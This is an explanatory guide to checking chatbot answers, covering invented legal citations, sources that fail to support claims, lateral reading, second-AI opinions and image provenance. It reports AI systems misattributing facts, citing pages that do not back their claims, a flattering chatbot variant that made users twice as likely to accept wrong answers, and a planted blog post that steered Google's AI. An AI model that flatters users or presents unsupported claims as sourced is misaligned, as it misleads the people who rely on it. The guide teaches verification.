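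Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted its 1,492 US entries in October and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives about the same split, 60 to 40, for June. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts, because there is no record of how many filings used AI and went unchallenged.

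The number of cases has been falling this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools explain most of the decline, and that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The counts for the latest quarters may still rise as new decisions reach the database.

Courts usually give people without lawyers only a warning, but some impose penalties. In January 2026, one federal court in California fined a self-represented litigant $500, and another in Washington State struck a litigant's filings from the record. By March, US courts had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

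A layperson can find most invented citations for free. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a lookup page, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, where a user pastes in a US case citation and gets the case it points to. The user should compare the names as well as the numbers. If the search fails, the case is missing from a collection of more than 18 million citations, which is good reason to drop the citation unless another database has the case.

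A citation can also misrepresent a real case. In one entry in Charlotin's database, a person arguing a tax dispute before an Australian tribunal without a lawyer cited four cases that didn't exist and misrepresented two others. Looking up the citations would have exposed the four fake cases, but finding the misrepresentations would have required reading the two real ones. A real case may also no longer be valid because a later court overturned it. Lawyers check for this with subscription databases. Free Law Project is building a free one, but for now laypeople have no equally reliable way to check.

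### Is it about the subject?

The title, the first few lines and the date usually show whether a page is about the right subject. The details matter, since a page about a state tax can't answer a question about the federal one.

Checking that a cited page is on the right topic catches few errors, because search engines are good at finding pages on a topic. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted from the New York Times, gives a typical example. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. All three cited pages were about the museum, but a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was vague about it, and the Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987.

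A second chatbot doesn't reliably catch citations that fail to support a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested leading models on legal citations and found that they accepted a case 40% to 63% of the time when it dealt with the right legal topic but made a different point.

### Does it state this claim?

On a computer, Ctrl+F (Command+F on a Mac) searches the open page for a word, and phone browsers have a "find in page" command. It is best to search for the part of the claim that would do harm if it were wrong. In the tax example, searching the tax agency's page for "October 15" seems to confirm the whole claim, but searching for "pay" leads to the passage that contradicts it.

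Sometimes readers can check a citation just by searching the linked page for a key term. A question about when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame produced an AI Overview that said there was no record of it and linked to the organization's own list of 165 members. Searching that list for "Ma" or "Yo-Yo" would have revealed his name in seconds.

More often, the search only shows the user where to start reading. They then need to read the whole paragraph, and sometimes the ones around it, to see whom a number describes, what year a rule applies to, and whether the writer was stating a fact or reporting someone else's opinion. A sentence saying that something "may" happen doesn't support a claim that it does, and a result in mice doesn't support a claim about people.

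A search can fail even when the page contains the claim. The page may have "one in five" where the chatbot wrote "20%", or the number may be in a chart that the browser can't search. Searching for a name or a distinctive noun can help. If a paywall hides the full text, the claim remains unchecked.

Many sources support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 3,342 real citations that DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open-weight model, gave in answer to biomedical research questions. AI judges rated 41% as fully supporting the claim and 46% as partly supporting it. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the sources rated as partly supporting a claim may well fully support it in the full text. A reader without access to the full paper faces the same uncertainty.

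### How often support is missing

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested links, relevance and support separately. Fourteen models used the web to research questions from a set of 130, then wrote reports with links. A program opened the links, and an AI judge decided whether each page was about the subject of the claim and whether it supported the stated facts.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of claims were supported. The table shows five of these models. The last column is the share of unsupported claims that a user could catch just by opening the link and glancing at the page, assuming that every claim with a dead link or an irrelevant page is unsupported.

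| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Claim supported | Unsupported claims caught at a glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% | 21% |

Across all 11 models, this catch rate ranges from 12% to 37%, so someone who opens every link but checks nothing else would miss at least six in ten unsupported claims.

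There are good reasons to think the support figures are too low. The judge counted claims as unsupported if it was uncertain or if the page didn't mention the fact. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every earlier sentence that had no link, including sentences the model may never have meant it to cover. In the relevance test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words. If it saw the same shortened text in the support test, it would have missed any support further down. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that cutting pages short like this makes unsupported claims look several times more common than they are.

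AI judges also make mistakes on this task. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight of them against reference answers, using a score that drops when a judge accepts unsupported claims or rejects supported ones. The highest score was 0.75 out of 1, and the differences between the eight were too small to show which was best. Onweller and colleagues did adjust their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

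Their sample may also be smaller than it looks. Several models completed 83.3%, 93.3% or 96.7% of their questions, which are whole numbers of questions out of 30 but not out of 130. This makes the ranking of individual models uncertain, but the gap between relevance and support is large for all of them.

### Longer research, weaker citations

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do before writing, from two tool calls to 150 (a tool call is roughly one search or one opened page). The pages GPT-5.4 cited supported 79% of its claims with two calls, 46% with ten, and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure fell less, from 80% to 58%. The links worked and the pages were relevant throughout.

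The researchers suspect that a model with more pages to draw on is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes work by Van Dort and Heuss that points to a possible cause inside the model. They found that whether a model attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

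According to *Verified Misguidance* (2026), earlier studies found that more citations make an answer seem more credible, whether or not the citations support it. For a single fact, such as a filing deadline, a short answer with one or two links is probably a better choice than a long report with a hundred, and it is quicker to check.

### Unsupported doesn't mean false

At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 factual questions from a public test called SimpleQA through Google Search and collected the AI Overviews. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model to check whether the cited text supported each claim.

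In early 2026, 91% of the overviews were correct, but the cited text supported only 67% of their individual claims. Of every 100 overviews, 39 were correct and fully supported, 52 were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and nine were wrong. A user who rejected every overview without full support would discard 52 correct answers and at most nine wrong ones.

Missing support is thus a poor reason to conclude that an answer is false. The user hasn't confirmed it yet and needs another source if the matter is important. Checking only the claim that matters should also cause fewer false alarms than checking the whole overview, since the unsupported part is often a side detail. But those details can be wrong too, and Oumi's 91% figure covers only the answer to the question itself.

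Between October 2025 and February 2026, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the accuracy of its answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, contains mistakes and its questions don't resemble what people actually search for. Mistakes in the test's answers could distort the 91% but not the 67%, which comes from comparing the overviews with the cited text. The complaint about unusual questions is more serious, because there may be fewer good pages about obscure trivia than about everyday topics. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the corrected version of SimpleQA, which Google prefers, are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. This answers the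 objection about mistakes better than the one about unusual questions.

Oumi has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a platform for building AI models and used its announcement to promote the model that did the judging. It reports checking the judges by hand on a small sample, including 25 accurate overviews. It compared claims only with the snippets that Google had marked as sources, and it concedes that Google's system may have used other text. Someone who reads the whole page would probably find support more than 67% of the time.

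Other counts vary widely. Xu and colleagues, cited in the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), classified only about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. The systems, questions and judging rules differ between these studies, so a layperson can't use any one figure as the error rate for their own question. Missing support seems to be much more common than a dead link.

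### What journalists and newer models add

Professional journalists did the same kind of judging by hand for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer (DW, 2025). They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

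The broadcasters' ratings avoid the weaknesses of AI judges and support the view that sourcing errors are more common than factual errors. But the broadcasters have their own stake in the results, because they want assistants to link to them more prominently. The ratings also date from June and July 2025, and every assistant's underlying model has changed since.

Newer models have become very good at quoting sources accurately. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checked whether models gave word-for-word quotations from a source for their clinical claims. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so for about 98% of their claims. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, managed 34% when the quotation had to come right beside the claim. Some products also display the supporting passage next to the answer. However, a real quotation would count towards the 98% even if it was about the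 wrong group of people and so didn't prove the claim.

### Four percent of whom?

Suppose a user reads in an AI summary of research on news habits that only 4% of people who get news from chatbots visit the original sources, and wants to put the number in a presentation. The summary links to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of a large annual survey by a research center at Oxford University.

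The link works, and the page is about this exact subject, with a section on how often people click through to original sources. The publisher is reputable and ran the survey itself. Searching the page for "4%" first finds 34%, 44% and 24%, then a 4% in a sentence about clicking through from AI. Many people would reasonably stop checking there and use the number.

The user can find the mistake by reading the paragraph around the 4% figure. The 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 countries, but only about 9% of them use chatbots for news. Among those users, the share who say they always or often click through is 4 divided by 9, or about 44%. Because both numbers are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 53%. The Reuters Institute reports it as 42% in the summary of the full survey.

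The AI summary took the right number from the right page but attached it to the wrong group, which made it wrong by a factor of about ten. It also changed "always or often" to "visit", which leaves out anyone who clicks through occasionally. The corrected figure is self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good.

Finding all this takes perhaps two minutes and requires no knowledge of survey research beyond asking "4% of whom?" The same question works for most percentages, including those that compare groups of different sizes. The 4% for chatbots is lower than the 19% for search engines and 17% for social media mostly because few people use chatbots for news. Among users of each, the figures are 42%, 44% and 36%.

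The result would have been worse if the AI summary had linked to a news article about the survey. In The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, a box of key points puts the 4% right after a figure for "active users", so readers could easily misread it the same way. The article correctly refers to all respondents further down. The marketing news site PPC Land wrongly presents the 4% as a share of the chatbot users surveyed. A user who followed a link to PPC Land and read the whole paragraph would find the false claim supported.

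### Does it deserve belief?

The quickest way to judge a source is to ask whether its publisher has first-hand knowledge. A tax agency sets its own filing rules, a court publishes its own opinions, and the Reuters Institute ran its own survey. PPC Land repeated someone else's number, so the user should follow its link, or search for the name of the survey, and read the original. This adds a minute or two and would have exposed the error.

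The publisher's name is usually at the top or bottom of the page, and an "About" page often shows what the publisher sells or campaigns for. A publisher's interest in the claim is a reason to look for the other side's reply, though it doesn't make the page wrong, as Oumi's study shows.

Chatbots can cite pages that a careful reader would reject. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes an AI Overview from February 2025 that presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, showed how easily someone can plant a source. He published a blog post that ranked him first among the journalists competing in an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google's AI named him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs. Google said that most examples of this kind involve searches people wouldn't actually do.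 In Germain's case, a user who opened the link would have seen that he wrote the post about himself.

The type of website cited is a weak clue to whether an answer is right. In Oumi's test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources. AI Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time when they were right and 7% when they were wrong, so a Facebook link hardly changes the odds. A museum's own post may be the best source for its opening hours, whereas a stranger's post about tax penalties is close to worthless.

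Users can also find it hard to tell whether AI wrote the cited page. Allaham and Diakopoulos, also cited in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, ran 19,154 pages cited by AI systems through a detector of AI-written text, which labeled about 16% of them as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, a user who follows a link will sometimes be checking one AI system's claim against another's. If the page names its author and links to its evidence, the user can at least check those.

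Even a reliable page can be out of date, like the spring 2020 articles that gave a July tax deadline, so the user should check the tax year before relying on a date.

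## Comparing the answer with other websites and other AI systems

A chatbot's links lead only to pages that the chatbot picked. A user who wants evidence from elsewhere can go to the body that decides or records the fact, find out what others say about a source, search the web for the claim, or ask a second AI system. It makes sense to consider these options in that order. An official page often settles the question, while the other options produce evidence that the user still has to weigh. Asking a second AI is usually quickest, but it comes last because the second AI can make the same mistake as the first.

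### Somebody sets the deadline

Many everyday questions have an answer only because somebody decides it. An airline decides how heavy a suitcase may be, and a state's election office publishes the deadline for registering to vote. Their pages can be badly written or out of date, but no other website is a more authoritative source.

Voting rules are a good test because they differ between US states and change from one election to the next. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 29% of chatbot answers to general voting questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 12% could have misled people in a way that affected their ability to vote. Two answers from the AI model Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, instead of November 3. Anyone who opened a state election website would have caught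 this error in a minute or so.

*AI and Elections*, by the US nonprofit States United, reports fewer errors. In late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers contained a factual mistake. In early 2026, the researchers collected 402 more answers, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no mistakes. They tested only two companies' products and asked different questions, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

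Accurate answers could still leave things out. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. A user who looked up every name on such a list would confirm that they were all real candidates but wouldn't learn who was missing. The user could find the missing names by comparing the answer with the state's own list of candidates.

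ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers. The figure was 88.2% for questions about polling places, probably because ChatGPT lacks the voter's address and has to refer them to the official lookup tool. For other questions, users often have to find the site themselves. Searching for the state's name and "election office" usually brings it up, and an address ending in .gov confirms that a government body runs it. The check takes perhaps two minutes. States United concedes that state sites vary in quality, but says changes to a deadline appear there first because the office that publishes it also administers it.

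No office can say whether a supplement helps people sleep or whether yesterday's viral news story is true, so the user has to judge which sources to believe.

### Leaving the page to learn about it

Reading a website carefully is a poor way to judge whether it is trustworthy. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites and searched for information on social and political issues. The historians and students were often fooled by features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking design.

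The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility* compares how students, historians and fact-checkers evaluated websites. Students and historians tended to read "vertically", staying on the page to study it. Fact-checkers read laterally, skimming the page and then opening new tabs to look for information about it on other websites. They also showed "click restraint", looking over the search results before choosing one instead of clicking on the first. When the researchers asked who had paid for a lawsuit in California, the fact-checkers quickly found credible information.

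Suppose a chatbot supports a claim about sweeteners by citing an institute with a neutral-sounding name. The institute's own "About" page may not mention that a soft drink company funds it. A lateral reader opens a new tab, searches for the institute's name and "funding", and scans the results for a newspaper, encyclopedia or public register that describes it. This takes a minute or two and needs no knowledge of sweeteners. If the institute has an obvious stake in the claim, the user can skip its 40-page report and look for a better source.

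Lateral reading takes some skill at searching. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students also left the page but searched badly, for example by not putting quotation marks around a phrase. Searching for an institute called the Center for Healthy Choices with quotation marks around its name returns mostly pages that name the institute, instead of any page about health and choices.

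Wineburg and McGrew compared existing groups of people, so their study can't show how much a layperson would gain from learning the technique. The study also included only ten fact-checkers, all of them professionals. The method still suits AI answers particularly well, because studying the answer itself reveals so little. A chatbot writes true and false sentences in the same confident style, and its answers have no letterhead or author to inspect.

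### When searching makes a false story more believable

Searching the web to check a recent false news story can make people more likely to believe it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common rating as correct.

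In the first experiment, 3,006 people each saw three articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging the articles. That group was 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%, which implies a rise from about 30% to about 36%.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched online, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% called it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had first rated it true switched to false or misleading. The third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and belief in the false ones still rose by 18% after people searched. In the fourth, which used articles about COVID-19, it rose by 20%.

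People in these three experiments judged each article twice, so some of the change could have come from simply thinking again. The first experiment compared separate groups, which avoids this problem, and found an effect of about the same size.

Aslett and colleagues looked for the cause in their fifth experiment, using a browser plug-in to record the top ten Google results that participants saw. The increase in belief was concentrated among people who saw lower-quality results. They attribute this to "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds unreliable pages and little else. Low-quality news sites copy each other's stories and often use distinctive phrases that reputable outlets don't. Fact-checks can take days or weeks to appear, and most false stories never get one. Someone who searches for a phrase from the headline may therefore find five pages that agree, without realizing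 that all five copied the same story.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, which is a benefit. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect on false claims. After 104 people searched the internet, they rated misleading videos as less credible than before, and the average score for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The topic alone can't explain the difference, because one of the experiments by Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19. The effect of searching may depend on whether somebody has already published a good rebuttal of the claim.

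Thousands of pages discuss tax deadlines, including one from the tax agency, so the topic is not a data void, but copied mistakes still cause trouble. A search for "tax extension until October 15" favors loosely worded pages that seem to confirm the false claim about payment. Searching for the question, in this case "when is tax payment due with an extension", works better than searching for the answer. It also helps to count sources by where they got their information, so that three websites citing the same press release count as one.

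### What 199 people did with a chatbot and a search button

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) examines what people do when they can use a chatbot, a search engine and a second AI for the same question, as they can in real life. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, press a button that opened ordinary Google results, or use any other website or AI. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

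The extension showed that most people looked beyond AI tools either for every question or for none. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one non-AI page for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 did so for some questions but not others. People were about equally likely to look elsewhere whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so personal habit seems to have mattered much more than anything suspicious in the answer.

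Only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened were links the chatbot had supplied. Those who checked its answers mostly ran their own searches.

People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more likely to answer correctly, but those who opened more AI pages (other chatbots or AI-written search summaries) did better. An increase of one standard deviation in AI pages opened was associated with about 22% higher odds of a correct answer.

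Nearly all of that advantage came from questions on which the chatbot was right. On those questions, the same increase was associated with about 70% higher odds of a correct answer. When the chatbot was wrong, it was associated with only about 12% higher odds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. A second AI therefore probably made people less likely to reject correct answers, but there is little sign that it helped them catch more wrong ones.

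Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. There is also a more basic reason to doubt that asking a second AI helped. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate overall, but they weren't more accurate on the particular questions for which they opened more than usual. People who like to use several AI tools may also be better at this sort of quiz. Or people may have opened extra AI pages for the questions they found hardest, which would hide a real benefit. Yazan and colleagues logged which pages people opened but not what the pages told them, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

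The questions also put web searches at a disadvantage. The researchers wanted questions that current chatbots still got wrong, and these were mostly ones on which web sources conflict. They took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The intended answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous and many pages wrongly call it the first. Another asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The intended answer is Colombia, but a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela higher. A quick search could easily confirm the wrong answer to either question, but it would probably work much better for checking a passport fee.

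Most participants said they looked for agreement between sources. Yazan and colleagues suspect that participants, who all saw the chatbot's answer first, tried to confirm it and accepted it once they found a single matching page. A user can reduce this risk by leaving the chatbot's answer out of the search. Typing "Asian elephants mirror test" brings up pages about elephants, most of which probably don't mention dolphins.

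Participants' sense of when to doubt the chatbot wasn't reliable either. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Those who felt familiar with the topic were worse at spotting wrong answers. People who knew more AI vocabulary, such as "hallucination" and "token", spotted more wrong answers, although they didn't check more often.

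Some participants got a warmer version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it.

The sample probably isn't typical. Most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been more comfortable with technology than the average chatbot user.

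### Two systems, one mistake

Two AI systems from different companies have usually been trained on much of the same public text. If they search the web, they may also read the same top results. Both can therefore repeat a mistake that appears on many pages or misread the same ambiguous sentence. In the questions about mirrors and plants, each system could independently give a wrong answer by relying on the same popular page.

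A second opinion is less useful the more often both systems make the same mistake. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 9% of questions, and each question has only one tempting wrong answer, so they always agree when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the second system repeats 9% of the first one's mistakes. The table compares this with a case where it repeats 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

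| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent mistakes | 60% of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 828 | 874 |
| One right, one wrong | 164 | 72 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 8 | 54 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1% | 5.8% |

Asking the second system exposes 91% of the first one's errors if the two make mistakes independently, but only 40% if they share mistakes. The user can't tell from the answers which is the case. If anything, shared mistakes look more reassuring, because the systems agree on 928 questions instead of 836.

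We can apply the rule for deciding when to check by valuing the user's time at $20 an hour. Suppose asking a second AI takes 30 seconds, which costs about 17 cents. If the answers differ, the user spends five minutes finding an official page that settles the question. Going straight to that page takes five minutes every time, which costs $1.67, but catches every error.

Asking the second AI is worth it once a mistake would cost more than about $5 if the systems' errors are independent, or about $8 if 60% are shared. The threshold for skipping the second AI and going directly to the official page changes much more, from about $150 with independent errors to about $26 with shared errors. In the tax example, wrongly paying in October would cost at least $60, so the choice depends on how many errors the systems share.

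Nobody knows that share for an arbitrary question. It was low for the constant errors that Tan and colleagues studied but is probably much higher for questions like those in the quiz, where popular pages point to the wrong answer.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research on false news stories by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others. AI models rejected 93% of the false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. This suggests that different models tend to fail on the same stories, those that fact-checkers haven't addressed.

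This factor alone would make shared failures only slightly more common. If half of all false stories had a fact-check and nothing else linked the models' mistakes, a second model would fail on about 16% of stories overall and about 20% of those that fooled the first. Other shared influences, such as the same misleading search results, would raise the second figure.

A second opinion is most independent when it comes from another company's system and the user leaves out the first system's answer. The earlier experiments on pushback showed that a stated opinion can sway a chatbot. If both systems cite the same page, their agreement adds little, and the user may as well read the page.

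### Chatbots against a page of search results

A chatbot with web access may now be a better starting point than a search engine's list of links for checking claims that somebody is actively spreading. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment by the US broadcaster and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a historic site that Russia had shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

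The chatbots clearly debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, according to Abu-Fadel. With the search engines, every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. These 18 results pages look very much like the data voids that Aslett and colleagues described.

NPR's test was lenient to both search results and chatbots. A page of results passed if it had one good link among several bad ones, although a hurried reader could easily click on a bad one. A chatbot's answer avoided complete failure if at least one of its opening, analysis and conclusion was right. In one case, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph.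 NPR judged the text of the answers and didn't test what readers took away from them.

AI-written summaries above the search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones for which they appeared. A user who wants a second opinion from an AI is therefore better off opening a chatbot than relying on the search engine's summary.

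Google objected that these questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. Fifteen stories is also a small sample. But the result fits the experience of Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, who told NPR that chatbots with web search are a "good way for users to start to investigate these issues". He now often uses AI tools to find sources on unfamiliar subjects, partly because they can read other languages. In some cases, the AI found and summarized the only page debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, so few English speakers would have found it with an ordinary search.

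Caulfield also recommends telling the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and summarize them, which usually produces a better answer. The question "Are you sure?" doesn't give the chatbot a specific task like this, so it may just apologize or repeat its answer.

The choice of second AI matters most when a government has an interest in the answer. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the user without a second opinion, though it doesn't confirm the false claim. The language of the question can also matter. NPR cites research in *Nature* in which models answered more favorably about China's government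 and leaders when the researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked the same questions in English.

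## Checking images, video and audio

Suppose a user sees a picture of a flooded street, captioned as their city this morning. Looking for other reports of the flood, as a lateral reader would, can show whether the flood happened. But it doesn't show where the picture came from, and the other reports may have used the same picture.

Real pictures with false captions seem to be more common than fakes. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports that they are the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. An older count in *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) found that fakes remained a small and stable share of the images fact-checkers verified, even as image generators spread. Generators have improved a lot since then, so that share may have grown. Still, the first thing to look for is an older copy of the picture, which can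 prove the caption false in a minute or two.

### Has the picture appeared before?

In a reverse image search, the user uploads a picture and the search engine looks for copies of it on the web. Google Images, Bing and TinEye offer this for free.

An engine can't compare an upload pixel by pixel with billions of pictures, so it stores a short code for each one. One simple code, often called a fingerprint, comes from shrinking the picture to a grid of gray squares, nine across and eight down, and noting whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 yes-or-no answers. A resized or re-saved copy gives nearly the same answers, so the engine can find it by looking for codes that differ in only a few places. Cropping or mirroring the picture changes far more of the answers.

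A neural network can get around this by turning each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its features. Pictures with similar contents get similar lists, even if one is a crop of the other. But a search for one flooded street also brings up other flooded streets, so the user has to compare details such as parked cars and shop signs to tell a copy from a lookalike.

If the first search finds nothing useful, the user can crop the picture to its most distinctive part, such as a shopfront or a monument, and search again. Cropping also helps when somebody has combined two photographs, because each part may have its own original. For a video, the user can pause on a frame that shows a landmark or a sign, take a screenshot and search with that image.

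*Investigating Misinformation Dissemination on Social Media in Pakistan* (2021) used both kinds of search on a set of 89 messages, 40% of which presented something in a false context. One showed the victim of a bomb blast in Europe, with a caption claiming that the victim was an artist who had insulted the Prophet Muhammad and burned to death in America after an electrical fault.

An older copy is the most useful result. If the same photo of the flooded street appeared on a news site in 2016, the caption is false and the user can stop checking. The sidebar of an old page can show new pictures, so it helps to open the page and confirm that the picture belongs to the old article. TinEye can sort results by the date it first found each copy, and the picture must be at least that old. Comparing the two versions can also expose an edit, such as an added sign.

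If every copy dates from the past few days, the picture could be a real photograph of a new event, a new fake, or an old photograph that nobody had posted before. The earliest copy may at least name the photographer.

If a reverse image search finds no match, the user has learned almost nothing. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of fact checks, points out that AI-generated images have no earlier version to find. The lack of a match therefore can't distinguish a new photograph from a newly generated image, although Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests that the search can help to show that a picture is "new and not created or altered by AI".

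There is no good figure for how often reverse image search catches misleading images. In *AMMeBa*, nearly all the fact checks that mention a search report a successful one, but fact-checkers have little reason to write about searches that failed. A study of miscaptioned pictures, *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images via Online Resources* (2021), gave people evidence from the web and asked what had helped them. Related images helped most often (64%), but the search sometimes failed to find the picture.

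Estimates of how long checking takes are also rough. In *MAD-Sherlock* (2024), 30 volunteers judged ten captioned pictures with the help of an AI system's analysis. They took about 13 minutes, or 78 seconds per picture. The researchers didn't time the task without the AI, but guessed it would take 30 to 45 minutes, or three to four and a half minutes per picture.

### Records attached to the file

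A provenance mark is information in a file about how the file was made. One kind, Content Credentials, is a signed record attached to the file, based on a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or app records what it did, including whether it used AI, adds a number computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Software that reads the credentials checks the signature and computes the number again. If somebody has changed the contents without updating the record, the new number won't match the recorded one.

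A valid credential is good evidence of what the signing company's product did. If it comes from an AI image generator, the user knows that AI had a part in the picture. If it comes from a camera, it is evidence that the picture is a photograph, though somebody could have photographed a screen. A credential from either source doesn't verify the caption.

An "invalid" credential can be a sign of tampering, but it isn't proof. According to Google, the Gemini app can also show this message because of a software bug or because the credential came from a product outside the approved list.

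The record can also disappear when someone uploads, downloads, resizes or screenshots the file, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Most pictures on social media have been through at least one of these steps.

### Watermarks hidden in the picture

OpenAI therefore also adds SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind that makes tiny changes to an image's pixels or a sound recording's frequencies. People can't perceive these changes, but matching software can detect them. A screenshot copies the pixels and usually the watermark with them. This year, people screenshotted a hoax image of US Senator Mitch McConnell and shared it across several platforms. The watermark survived, and detecting it exposed the hoax, as The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports.

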